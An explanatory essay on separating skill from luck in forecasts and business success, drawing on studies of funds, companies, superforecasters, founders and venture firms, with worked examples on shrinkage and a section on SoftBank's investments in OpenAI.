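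In the simulations with complete records, about 7 funds were skilled and 133 were not. The skilled funds had an average alpha of 4.5% a year, compared with about zero for the unskilled funds. But the best result averaged 11.1% in the skilled group and 13.6% in the unskilled group. An investor who chose the fund with the highest return would therefore often have chosen a lucky one.

### Companies that stayed on top

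Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, applied a similar test to companies. They described an early version in Ivey Business Journal's *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio?*. Each year they sorted American listed companies into ten equal groups by profit relative to assets, after allowing for industry, size and other factors, and they counted how often companies moved between groups. A company in the top tenth, for example, had a 49% chance of staying there the next year. They then simulated 41 years of business 1,000 times, with each of more than 17,000 companies moving between groups at random according to these odds.

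*Business Success Is Mostly Luck And Not Managerial Excellence* (2009), a blog post, gives one result from an early version of the research. Of 856 companies with 11 years of data, 45 had been in the top tenth at least five times, while the simulations would have produced 37 such companies. Any one of the 45 was therefore 82% likely to be a false positive, meaning that its record looked exceptional but was no better than the simulations would produce. Another post, *Lucky or Good?* (2010), gives the total as 865 companies but has the same 45 and 37.

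If each year's ranking were independent of the last, only two or three of the 856 companies would reach the top tenth five times by chance. The simulations produced 37 because a company that had one good year was likely to have another, whatever had caused the first.

This is also the best reason to question the test. A company may stay on top because its managers are good, but the simulation treats the average amount of persistence as something all companies share. Researchers have therefore not shown that the 37 companies were merely lucky, and the blog post's title goes too far. In the Ivey article, Henderson and colleagues claim only that nobody can confidently say these companies were not lucky. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, likewise argue that anyone inferring ability from a long run of success should allow for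 the way early success makes later success easier.

The 2012 paper, which used data from 1965 to 2008, found more long-lasting high performers than chance would produce, but also enough false positives to fool many observers. Such companies are rare by other measures too. *Sustained competitive advantage* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2002) studied 6,772 firms over 25 years and found that only a very small minority performed exceptionally well, and very rarely for long. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* reports that a later search by Henderson and colleagues found fewer than 350 standouts among more than 25,000 companies over 45 years.

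Popular books about great companies rarely apply such a strict standard. Henderson and colleagues checked companies praised in 11 studies of success and had enough information to classify 150 of them. Only 30 had records that were less than 10% likely to be false positives. These included 3 of 13 companies from *In Search of Excellence* and none of 8 from *Good to Great*. Merck passed with 22 years in the top tenth, while a drug company observed for all 41 years needed 15.

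A common mistake in reporting tests of luck is to treat the probability that an unskilled person would do this well as the probability that someone who did this well is unskilled. Benhamou and colleagues define a manager's "luck percentage" as the probability that an unskilled manager would do at least as well, and the "skill percentage" as the remainder. In the corporate simulations, 4.3% of companies with 11-year records reached the top tenth five times by chance. A real company that did so would therefore have a skill percentage of nearly 96%, even though 82% of such companies could be false positives. Treating five correct calls as 31-to-1 evidence that a commentator is skilled is the same error.

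### Forecasters who stayed good

The clearest evidence that some people have a lasting skill at prediction comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It won the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011, and could revise them until the question closed. Every question had a deadline and rules for deciding the answer, and the organisers scored the forecasts with a version of the Brier score. The organisers also knew exactly how many people had taken part, whereas journalists looking for someone who foresaw a change never know how many people made predictions.

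After the first year, the project chose about 60 of its roughly 2,800 volunteers, the top 2%, as superforecasters. Some were bound to have been lucky, just like the 31 commentators. But the organisers could test them on new questions, and if luck alone had put them at the top, they would have fallen back to average. Instead, they stayed highly accurate for two more years, over hundreds of questions, as Mellers and colleagues reported in the 2015 paper *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*.

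In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner add that the superforecasters increased their lead over other forecasters. They warn against concluding that luck played no part. The project had put the superforecasters into teams together and told them how well they had done. Better discussion and stronger motivation could have improved their forecasts enough to hide the regression toward the mean.

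Regression is easier to see in individuals. Each year, about 30% of the superforecasters dropped out of the top 2%. Across forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was about 0.65. In a simple model where a result is skill plus luck, this correlation equals skill's share of the variance, so about 65% of the variation in a year's scores came from lasting differences between people. Someone who scored two standard deviations better than average one year would be expected to score 1.3 standard deviations better than average the next. The lasting differences probably included effort as well as how well people reasoned.

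If luck alone had decided the scores, only one or two of 60 superforecasters would have stayed in the top 2% the following year, rather than about 42 (70%). But only about a quarter would have stayed if scores followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.65 from one year to the next. The special teams may explain much of the gap between a quarter and 70%, so the 70% is not a reliable estimate of how long forecasting skill lasts without them.

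The superforecasters could also learn from their mistakes on many short-term questions, an advantage that people who predict distant technologies lack. Their skill may not carry over to AI. Todd found that they had underestimated progress in that field.

Anyone can still copy the project's method of choosing people by one set of predictions and judging them by another. For a famous technologist, the second set should be everything they predicted after becoming famous, because those predictions cannot have helped make them famous. If the technologist was one of the 31 lucky commentators, about half of their later even-odds predictions will be wrong. The later bets of startup founders and venture investors can be used the same way, provided that early success did not improve their chances.

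## Why one spectacular correct call can be weak evidence

The 1,000 imaginary commentators all guessed in the same way, so luck alone decided which of them had perfect records. Real forecasters also differ in how readily they predict extreme outcomes. Those who predict them most often will make more than their share of the spectacular correct calls, even if their judgement is poor.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, turned this observation into a formal argument. They concluded that correctly predicting a rare event, such as a huge commercial hit, can be a sign that someone is a bad forecaster. A correct prediction that few people shared is strong evidence of skill only if unskilled people are no more likely than others to predict unusual events, and Denrell and Fang think they are often more likely to.

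### How a careful forecaster treats a noisy signal

Forecasters work from imperfect information. An investor judging a start-up might look at its early sales, which depend partly on how good the product is and partly on passing circumstances:

signal = truth + noise

A very high signal probably owes something to favourable noise, just as a team's excellent season probably owes something to luck. A careful forecaster therefore moves the signal toward the average before announcing a forecast, a step statisticians call shrinkage. If truth and noise are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the forecast with the smallest mean squared error is:

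forecast = signal × variance of truth / (variance of truth + variance of noise)

The noisier the signal, the more the forecaster should shrink it. A careless forecaster skips this step and announces the signal itself.

If truth and noise each have a variance of 1, the careful forecast is half the signal and the careless forecast is all of it. Outcomes above 2, which we can call big hits, happen about 2.3% of the time. The careless forecaster predicts one whenever the signal is above 2, about 7.9% of the time, while the careful forecaster predicts one only when the signal is above 4, about 0.23% of the time.

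The careless forecaster's error equals the noise, so the mean squared error is 1.0. Someone who ignored the signal and always predicted the average would do equally well. The careful forecaster's error is half the noise minus half the truth, so the mean squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. The table shows how each would do in 10,000 forecasts, about 228 of which concern future big hits.

| | Careful | Careless |
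|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Big hits predicted | 23 | 786 |
| Predicted big hits that happened | 14 | 145 |
| Share of these predictions that were right | 61% | 18% |
| Share of all big hits caught | 6% | 64% |

The careless forecaster makes about ten times as many spectacular correct calls. An audience that remembers only those calls would mistake the worse forecaster for the better one.

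### What the correct call adds

If careful and careless forecasters are equally common, someone who correctly predicted a big hit is about 91% likely to be careless, because careless forecasters make 145 of every 159 such predictions.

Being right still counts in the forecaster's favour. Before anyone knows the outcome, a forecaster who predicts a big hit is 97% likely to be careless. That figure drops to 91% if the prediction comes true and rises to nearly 99% if it fails. Most of the evidence against the forecaster comes from the fact that they made such a prediction at all.

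These figures hold only if the two forecasters have equally good information. A forecaster with a less noisy signal can reasonably make more extreme forecasts. If the variance of the noise were a quarter as large, a careful forecaster would use 80% of the signal, predict about 127 big hits in 10,000 forecasts and be right about 91 of them. In a population split evenly between such experts and the careless forecasters, 39% of the correct calls would come from the experts. A correct extreme call is therefore much better evidence of skill in a field where bold forecasters are mostly better informed than in one where they are mostly more excitable.

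### Experiments and economists

Denrell and Fang supported their model with two laboratory experiments and with economists' forecasts collected by the Wall Street Journal. In the Harvard Business Review interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) said the laboratory results agreed with the model. People whose wild bets succeeded were remembered for those successes but were, on average, the worst predictors. Denrell thought personality explained the wild predictions in the laboratory, whereas forecasters elsewhere may also make bold predictions to attract an audience.

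Keohane (2011), in the Boston Globe article *That guy who called the big one?*, describes Denrell and Fang's analysis of a newspaper survey that asked about 50 economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. Denrell and Fang used the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted one as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six in all, had the worst overall record, missing the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

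Sung Won Sohn, then the head of a bank holding company, came first in the final survey after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds. He had predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He took this as a sign that people had money to spend.

The pattern was not limited to one or two people. According to Daily Speculations, a blog that criticised the study, the correlation between forecasters' success with extreme outcomes and their average error was 0.53. The blog objects that this correlation arises naturally from the way Denrell and Fang measured success. The objection has some merit, since people who often make extreme forecasts will correctly predict more extreme outcomes and also make more large errors. But Denrell and Fang proposed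 this same mechanism, and it matters to an audience that hears about the correct predictions without knowing how many extreme forecasts a person made.

The blog's complaint that three years is too short is more serious. The period contains at most seven surveys, all about the same economy. An economist who consistently expected high inflation was making much the same prediction each time, so there were few independent predictions to judge. A more demanding test would count correct extreme forecasts in one period and measure the same forecasters' accuracy in a later one, as the Good Judgment Project did when it tested its superforecasters on new questions.

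The study also counted fairly small departures from the average forecast as extreme. Under its 20% rule, a forecast of 1.25% for an interest rate is extreme when the average forecast is 1%. Predicting that a technology will transform the economy departs much further from the usual course of events. Under the model, shrinkage should matter even more for such predictions, but the survey can't confirm that.

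An extreme forecast also doesn't always show what its author believes. Denrell chose the Wall Street Journal survey partly because the economists had no incentive to be optimistic. But *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), which used the same panel, cites research suggesting that professionals may have reasons to be more extreme than accuracy alone would justify. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) gives one such reason, which is that the most accurate forecaster gets far more attention than the runner-up. Exaggerating makes winning less likely, but it can be worthwhile because a winner who stood apart from the crowd doesn't have to share the credit. People who exaggerate for this reason may have better judgement than their forecasts suggest, but listeners have only the forecasts and should discount them either way.

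### Checking only after a crisis

The economist Nouriel Roubini warned an audience at the International Monetary Fund in 2006 that the United States faced a housing bust and a deep recession. He was right and became famous as "Dr. Doom". Keohane lists some of his later misses. In January 2009 Roubini said oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March he said the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would fall below 600 that year, but it closed the year above 1,115. Keohane picked these misses to make a point, so they don't measure Roubini's overall accuracy, but they show that someone can be right about a crisis and badly wrong about the recovery.

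Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated how forecasters fare when audiences judge them only after extreme outcomes. The simulated outcomes had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another, the "extremist," had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12.

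This selection can also harm careful forecasters who failed to predict a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public. The Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

In these simulations, when the information is good enough to predict outcomes closely, the first forecaster is more accurate than the extremist even about extreme outcomes. The problem is therefore worst in fields where prediction is difficult, and the poor record of long-range technology forecasts suggests that technology is one of those fields.

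Lerch and colleagues advise against choosing cases by their outcomes, but evaluators can safely choose them by what the forecaster said. For Roubini, that would mean collecting every crisis he predicted and checking how many occurred. If forecasters give probabilities for the whole range of outcomes, evaluators can also use scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. On one such score, where lower is better, the first forecaster got 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. Evaluators should also count the crises a forecaster missed, because someone who never predicts a crisis will have no false alarms.

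### Why the highest performers may not be the most able

Even if nobody exaggerates, the people with the very best results may be less able on average than those just below them. In a 2012 paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu showed how this can happen. Denrell explains on his website that an extreme result suggests strong "rich-get-richer" dynamics rather than exceptional skill. In these dynamics, early success brings later success.

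In a hypothetical example, 200 people work in a steady field, where luck matters little, and 200 work in a snowballing field, where an early lucky break can grow into an enormous success. Half the people in each field are skilled.

| | Good results | Spectacular results |
|---|---|---|
| Steady field, skilled | 50 | 1 |
| Steady field, unskilled | 5 | 0 |
| Snowballing field, skilled | 20 | 12 |
| Snowballing field, unskilled | 16 | 9 |

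Of the 91 people with good results, 70 (77%) are skilled, compared with 13 (59%) of the 22 with spectacular results. Nearly all the spectacular results come from the snowballing field, where success is weak evidence of ability.

The effect disappears if the observer knows each person's field, because within either field a spectacular result is slightly better evidence of skill than a good one. The mistake is to compare people across fields by the size of their success without accounting for how much luck affects results in each field.

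The most successful can also be less likely to be skilled than the moderately successful when everyone faces the same kind of luck, provided that luck is occasionally enormous. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) models an industry in which half the firms are skilled. A skilled firm's performance is 1 plus luck, and an unskilled firm's is 0 plus luck. If luck follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, a firm that scores 2 is 82% likely to be skilled, and one that scores 10 is almost certain to be. If luck instead follows a distribution with a "long tail", in which huge values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve, a firm that scores 2 is 71% likely to be skilled and one that scores 10 is 55% likely to be. At a score of 100 the probability is close to 50%, because skill adds only one point and luck of 100 is almost as likely as luck of 99.

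Luck also has to persist for longer survival to be weaker evidence of skill. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens ran simulations in which new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth of an industry every period. When each firm's long-tailed luck stayed the same for life, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. When firms drew new luck every period, the proportion of skilled firms kept rising, because each period was a separate test.

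This argument therefore applies less to a hit rate than to fame or wealth. A hit rate counts each prediction only once, however spectacular, while a single early success can keep bringing in followers and money for decades. The argument also doesn't show that the best performers are usually less able.

### When frequent callers of extremes are useful

People sometimes want a forecaster to catch rare, important events even if that means a higher average error. A venture capital fund may lose far more by missing one great company than by investing in several bad ones, and a government may prefer several false alarms to an epidemic it did not prepare for.

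In the worked example, the careless forecaster catches about 130 more big hits in 10,000 forecasts than the careful one, but also raises about 630 more false alarms. Someone who acted on every prediction of a big hit would therefore do better with the careless forecaster only if missing a big hit were more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

The careless forecaster's predictions are also informative. When this person predicts a big hit, the chance of one is 18% rather than the usual 2.3%, and the average outcome is 1.3 rather than the usual 0. An investor with time to investigate could use these predictions as a source of ideas. But more than four in five of them will still be wrong, so the investor should not be as confident in them as the forecaster is.

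A careful forecaster who gives probabilities can be even more useful. If the signal is exactly 2, this forecaster's best guess is only 1, but the chance of a big hit is about 8%, and someone who badly needs to avoid missing one can decide to act on that. The careful forecaster has the same information as the careless one but interprets it better. People who often predict extremes are most useful when no careful forecaster will discuss remote possibilities, or when careful forecasters publish only their single best guess.

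False alarms use up money and attention, and people may stop listening before a real emergency. The case for listening to someone who often raises alarms is strongest when their claim takes little time or money to check. It is weak when acting on the claim would be expensive and hard to reverse, as when a company closes a profitable business because a futurist says the market will vanish.

### Telling a reasoned outlier from a habitual one

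The best evidence is how often the person makes extreme predictions and how many of them come true. In the worked example, a careless forecaster has a 77% chance of getting at least one big call right in 100 forecasts, compared with 13% for a careful one. An audience that hears only that someone got a big call right should therefore suspect carelessness. But if someone makes only two big calls in 100 forecasts and both are right, that record is about 24 times as probable for a careful forecaster as for a careless one. Denrell said in his interview that even two successful bold predictions are more likely a fluke. That is reasonable if the rest of the person's record is unknown, but too pessimistic if it is known to contain no false alarms.

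Most public records are too short for this comparison, so an evaluator must often also examine the reasoning. Sohn's reasoning was thin by his own account. One company's sales of expensive jeans are a noisy signal about prices in a whole country, and a careful forecaster would have changed an inflation forecast only slightly because of them. A forecaster with good reasons for an outlying prediction can point to evidence strong enough to justify departing from the usual rate, and can explain why other informed people have overlooked or underweighted it.

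It also helps to look at what the person says when the evidence is ordinary. Someone who goes by evidence will agree with the majority on most questions and depart from it in different directions at different times. A habitual outlier tends to err on the same side, always expecting a crash or always a breakthrough. This applies both to people who forecast very fast AI progress and to those who keep predicting that it is about to stall. Someone can stay on one side for years without being careless, since the evidence may have pointed that way throughout, but they should be able to say what would change their mind.

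Someone with good reasons for an unusual forecast will often give an unlikely event a higher probability than others do, without calling it certain. If most people think a breakthrough has a 2% chance and one person gives it 20%, that person is making a bold claim but still sees an 80% chance that it won't happen.

A forecaster can also be accurate without being bold. Denrell considers the statistician Nate Silver a good predictor, although when Silver correctly forecast the result in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election, many others were saying the same thing with less precision. Denrell also thinks the people who expected Elvis Presley or the Beatles to fail were probably sensible, given what they knew. Someone who had predicted that the Beatles would outsell every other artist would have been right, but without good grounds.

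## What business success shows about foresight

The record company that signed the Beatles in 1962 made a fortune, whether or not anybody there expected the band to become so popular. Founders and investors can likewise succeed without much foresight. A company may do well because its founder anticipated a change in technology, but also because of good management, a favourable year or better access to money. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by following people who start or finance several companies.

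### Founders who succeed again

In *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (2010), Gompers, Kovner and colleagues studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had raised venture capital, nearly all between the mid-1980s and 2000. Of the founders, 708 started more than one such company. A company counted as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by December 2007. With industry, year, location and similar factors held constant, founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with 21% for first-time founders and 22% for those who had failed before.

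The business magazine Entrepreneur quoted different figures from the same research, 18% for first-timers and 20% for those who had failed, which come from an earlier draft. The conclusion about skill was also firmer in a 2006 draft by Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, *Skill vs. Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, than in the published paper.

Founders who had failed before did about as well as beginners, so experience alone seems to have helped very little. Previous success helped more, but seven in ten of the successful founders still failed at their next attempt. The published rates imply a correlation of only about 0.1 between the results of a founder's first company and a later one. Among forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65. Much of that gap arises because one yes-or-no result is a far noisier measure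 than a year of forecasts, but that result is all anyone has when judging a founder by a single company.

The study may understate how much founders differ. Gompers and colleagues suspect that the very best founders are too rich or too busy to start another company, and that the very worst cannot raise money for one.

### Good years and good managers

Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues used differences like this to split a founder's success into two parts. The first, market timing, is the success rate of other companies that started in the same industry and year. The second is whatever remains. They call it managerial skill, although it also includes the quality of the business idea and, for any one company, luck. Leaving out their smaller adjustments, the split works like this, with 1 for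 a company that went public and 0 for one that did not:

| First company | Result | Market timing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1983 | 1 | 0.52 | +0.48 |
| Computers, 1983 | 0 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| Computers, 1985 | 1 | 0.18 | +0.82 |
| Computers, 1985 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.18 |

Both parts predicted how a founder's later companies would do. Founders whose first company was better timed than three-quarters of the others had a 30.5% chance of succeeding later, compared with 23.7% for founders whose first company was better timed than only a quarter. The same comparison for the remainder gave 30.5% and 23.4%.

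Founders who had started a company in a good industry and year tended to do so again. Gompers and colleagues argue that luck would not repeat in this way and conclude that market timing is partly a skill.

However, 61% of second companies were in the same industry as the first. Someone who started an internet company in 1994 and another in 1997 would appear to have timed the market well twice, but may just have stayed in the same industry during a long boom. The paper's results are consistent with this explanation. When a founder's first company scored 10 percentage points higher on timing, the next one entered an industry and year with a success rate about 1.7 points higher. Allowing for industry reduced this difference to 1.1 points, and allowing for both industry and year reduced it to 0.2, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

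That last comparison is strict, because picking a good industry and year is most of what a skilled market timer does, so it doesn't show that the skill is absent. But a founder can start a company in a good year just because that was when they left university or lost a job, and the data don't record what anyone expected.

Later research offers more evidence of skill at running companies than of foresight. In the research poster *Returns of Firms Founded by Serial Entrepreneurs*, Pang and Levinson (2023) found that previously successful founders outperformed one-time founders, even after allowing for the returns of companies that started at the same time. *When Starting Companies, Experience Matters* (Walsh, 2019) describes a study of about 215,000 Danish firms by the economists Kathryn Shaw and Anders Sørensen. Serial founders' firms had roughly twice the sales of novices' firms, and their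 second firms sold 55% more on average than their first.

Shaw argues that luck cannot explain the improvement because luck doesn't repeat, and that the improvement suggests founders learn from success. This is plausible, but a lucky first success can also leave a founder with money and customers that help the second firm. People whose first firm did badly may also be less likely to open another. Most of the Danish firms were small businesses, and running a second shop better than the first doesn't require a view about the future of technology.

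### Venture firms and the deals they are offered

Venture capital firms provide a better test of foresight because they make many investments and can move between industries. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, working paper 2018, journal article 2020) studied American venture firms' investments from 1961 to 2008 and followed the results until 2016. About one investment in five led to a public offering. Each additional public offering among a firm's first ten investments raised the rate among its later ones by about 1.6 percentage points. A firm with five early offerings would thus be expected to have a later rate about five points higher than a firm with two.

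Roughly half of this advantage disappeared when Nanda and colleagues compared only investments in the same year, state, industry and stage of company development. It also faded with time, and little remained after a firm's sixtieth investment.

To find out where the early success came from, they replaced each firm's own early results with those of other firms that had invested in the same kinds of companies at the same time. The other firms' results don't reflect the firm's talent for picking or advising particular companies, yet they predicted its later success about as well as its own early results did. Early success seems to have depended mostly on being in the right market at the right time.

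Nanda and colleagues then checked whether the successful firms could find the next good market. Firms that stayed in their original markets kept doing well for a while, because good markets tend to stay good. But when firms with early successes moved into kinds of investment that were not among their first ten, they chose no better than other firms. This is close to a direct test of whether rich investors can spot coming trends, and it showed no sign that they can.

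The test counts a company that repaid its investors a thousandfold the same as one with a modest public offering, so it could fail to detect a talent for finding the few companies that produce much of the profit in venture capital.

Early success changed which investments the firms made. They joined larger groups of investors, became better connected, and moved from first funding rounds toward later ones, when it is easier to see which companies will do well. Controlling for these changes removed 57% to 74% of the advantage that successful firms still had within the same kinds of investment. Nanda and colleagues conclude that success gave firms access to better deals, though their evidence is indirect because they could not see which deals each firm was offered. Investors describe their work in similar terms. Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, described success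 as "probably 10% about picking, and 90% about sourcing the right deals".

Access would also help explain why venture firms stay ahead for longer than the mutual funds whose results look much like luck. Anyone can buy a listed share at the market price, but a promising startup can choose its investors.

### Can founders have timing skill if investors don't?

People could be good judges of timing in their own field and ordinary judges elsewhere, which would reconcile the findings about founders and venture firms. A founder may work in an industry for years before starting a company there, and may recognise when customers are ready or a component has become cheap enough. A venture firm spreads its money over many companies and knows less about each. Gompers and colleagues also gave founders credit for staying in a good industry, while Nanda and colleagues' strictest test covered only moves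 into new markets.

If so, a person's success in making computer chips is some reason to trust their predictions about chips, but a much weaker reason to trust their predictions about when machines will be able to do all human work. Both sets of results would also make sense if neither group had any timing skill, since long booms would make both look skilled. The available data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

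Firm averages may also hide talented individuals. Nanda and colleagues cite research by Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf, who found that performance persisted mostly among individual partners rather than firms. But partners can take their contacts with them when they change firms, so access could explain this finding too.

### How success feeds on itself

A first success can fund a second. According to Walsh, Elon Musk received $22 million from the sale of his first company in 1999 and $165 million from the sale of PayPal three years later, before going on to SpaceX and Tesla. Success also brings a reputation. Gompers and colleagues found that founders who timed their first company well did better with their next one than others in the same industry and year. They think a good record attracts better engineers, customers and suppliers.

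Investors don't distribute these advantages strictly according to skill. *Financing the Next VC-Backed Startup* compares men and women who had founded the same startup and so shared its success or failure. Among those who founded another venture-backed company after a success, the women raised 24.6% less capital than their former male co-founders, though the study found no evidence that the founders differed in quality.

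Self-reinforcing success changes how much the next success proves. Denrell and colleagues made this point with their two imaginary fund managers, Robin, who succeeded twice, and Grace, who failed and then succeeded. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for each manager's two results shows why Grace came out ahead:

Robin: (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.70 / 0.595) = 1.5 × 1.18 = 1.8

Grace: (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.50 / 0.05) = 0.67 × 10 = 6.7

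Robin's second success contributes a ratio of only 1.18, because by then the fund is so famous that almost anyone could do well with it. Grace's success, achieved without money or fame, contributes a ratio of 10.

Sometimes money helps only people with the skill to use it well, so a large budget may not rescue a bad film. In another version of the model, a first success raises the chance of succeeding again to 90% for skilled people but only 50% for unskilled people, while a first failure cuts the chances to 15% and 5%. If skilled and unskilled people are equally common at the start, someone who succeeds and then fails is 23% likely to be skilled, compared with 37% for someone who fails twice. A failure can therefore be stronger evidence of a lack of skill when the person had the advantages of an earlier success.

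Denrell and colleagues looked for the underdog effect in Canadian ice hockey. Youth teams group players by calendar year, so a boy born in January is nearly a year older than a teammate born in December and tends to get more attention from coaches. Almost 40% of Canadian professionals were born between January and March, and only about 10% between October and December. Yet among those who reached the National Hockey League, players with late birthdays generally scored more points and earned more. Those who had also missed out on the junior league did especially well, although there were few of them. Another possible explanation is that early setbacks made these players work harder.

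The second set of data excludes that explanation because it concerns songs, which cannot work harder. In Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Salganik and colleagues, people could listen to 48 songs and download the ones they liked. Some chose without knowing what others had downloaded, and their choices served as a measure of each song's quality. Eight other groups, each of about 700 people, saw the songs ranked by popularity. Denrell and colleagues found that songs popular with the first 30 people in a group were better on average. But among songs with the same final popularity, those with an early lead were slightly worse, because the lead had helped them reach that popularity.

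The difference was small. Suppose two songs each finish with 5% of the downloads, but one had 1% after the first 30 people and the other had 8%. The fitted results imply that if people chose independently, the slow starter would get 2.6% of downloads and the early leader 2.4%. An early advantage is therefore a reason to discount later success somewhat, but it doesn't justify preferring everyone who once failed.

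### Forecasts that founders make come true

Founders can also help bring about what they predict. Suppose a founder predicts that most taxis in a city will be electric within five years, then raises money to build charging stations and lease cars to drivers. The chance that the prediction comes true might be 10% without the company and 40% with it. If it does come true, someone using the 10% figure could conclude that a skilled forecaster was up to 10 times as likely as an unskilled one to get it right. But an informed outsider who knew about the company's plans would have put the chance at 40%, which limits the ratio to 1 / 0.4 = 2.5.

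The founder still deserves credit for making the change happen. The ability to do that is relevant to predictions about the founder's own product, but it matters much less when a prediction depends on something no company controls, such as how hard a scientific problem will turn out to be. The head of an AI company can decide how much to spend on computing and when to release a model, but not what the model will be able to do.

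A forecast can influence the outcome. Engineers, customers and lenders often hesitate to commit to a startup until they know others will, and a famous founder's confidence may persuade them all to commit. This gives founders a reason to announce earlier dates than they privately expect. Pessimists can have the same effect, as when a prominent investor predicts a bank will fail and frightens its depositors into withdrawing their money.

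### Getting rich with the wrong theory

Some founders succeed by executing well in a market everyone can already see. When Google launched in 1998, millions of people were already using other search engines. Its founders succeeded by building a better one, which didn't require them to foresee that people would search the web.

Other founders start from a mistaken prediction and recover from it. Stewart Butterfield set out to build an online game in the early 2000s and another about seven years later, and neither lasted. The first team turned its photo-sharing tool into Flickr, which Yahoo bought in 2005. The second turned its internal messaging system into Slack, which Salesforce bought in 2021 for about $27.7 billion. This is impressive evidence that Butterfield can recognise a useful product and build a company around it, but he was wrong both times when he predicted what people would want.

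Investors can even profit while being wrong about most of their investments. Suppose someone puts $1 million into each of 20 startups, loses everything on 19 and makes 100 times the original stake on the last. The investor has turned $20 million into $100 million with a hit rate of 5%. If an investment either fails completely or pays back a fixed multiple, it is worth making whenever:

probability of success > 1 / multiple

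An investor who could make a hundredfold return needs to believe only that the chance of success is above 1%, so investing doesn't show that they expected the company to succeed.

### Masayoshi Son's bets

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, has had huge successes and huge failures. He turned a $20 million stake in the Chinese online retailer Alibaba into tens of billions of dollars, according to Singh, in *From Jack Ma to Robot Ma*. He later put $16 billion into WeWork, an office-rental company that went bankrupt, according to Reuters' *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026). Singh adds that Son sold a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia before the AI boom and that SoftBank's humanoid robot, Pepper, failed. But the value of the chip designer Arm, another SoftBank investment, has grown fivefold since it listed its shares in 2023.

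Son gained more money on Alibaba than he lost on WeWork, but Alibaba still counts as only one success when judging his foresight. The investment returned at least a thousand times what he put in. If he expected a return that large, the bet would have been reasonable even if he had given Alibaba only a 1 in 500 chance. Its success shows that he was willing to take an excellent gamble, but not how likely he thought it was to pay off.

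Son's current bet is on OpenAI. In June 2026 he told shareholders that SoftBank would concentrate on infrastructure for an age of artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), with Arm and OpenAI at the center, according to 财闻's *孙正义豪赌AI！宣布全面转向“ASI时代”基础设施* (2026). SoftBank's latest payment to OpenAI, $10 billion on 1 October, brought its total investment to $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

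This investment reveals more about Son's beliefs than the Alibaba investment does. For SoftBank to make a thousandfold gain, OpenAI would have to be worth about $500 trillion, comparable to the wealth of all the world's households. If SoftBank can realistically make at most five times its money, the bet is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 20%.

Borrowing also makes timing important. In October 2025 SoftBank sold its entire remaining Nvidia stake for $5.83 billion, partly to pay for OpenAI (Jiji Press, *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit*, 2025). More recently it has borrowed instead of selling, paying for the October instalment with bonds. Reuters puts the highest interest rate on them at 9.75% a year, on a bond due in 2034. An investment has to roughly double in eight years to earn that much. Son could therefore be right about AI and still lose money if the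 profits arrive too late.

SoftBank's bet on OpenAI is ahead on paper so far. SoftBank valued its holding at $99.6 billion (Singh, *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*). That is $35 billion more than it has invested, or $45 billion more if the valuation predates the last payment. But SoftBank's results have swung widely. It made 1.9 trillion yen ($12 billion) in the first three months of 2026, its fifth profitable quarter in a row (The Standard, *SoftBank records US12 billion fourth quarter profit*), then lost 1.1 trillion yen ($7 billion) between July and September (Kageyama, 2026, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*). On 20 November its shares fell by as much as 16.58% (EconoTimes, 2026, *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI*). These swings mostly reflect what investors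 will pay for AI companies, which can change much faster than the prospects for superintelligence.

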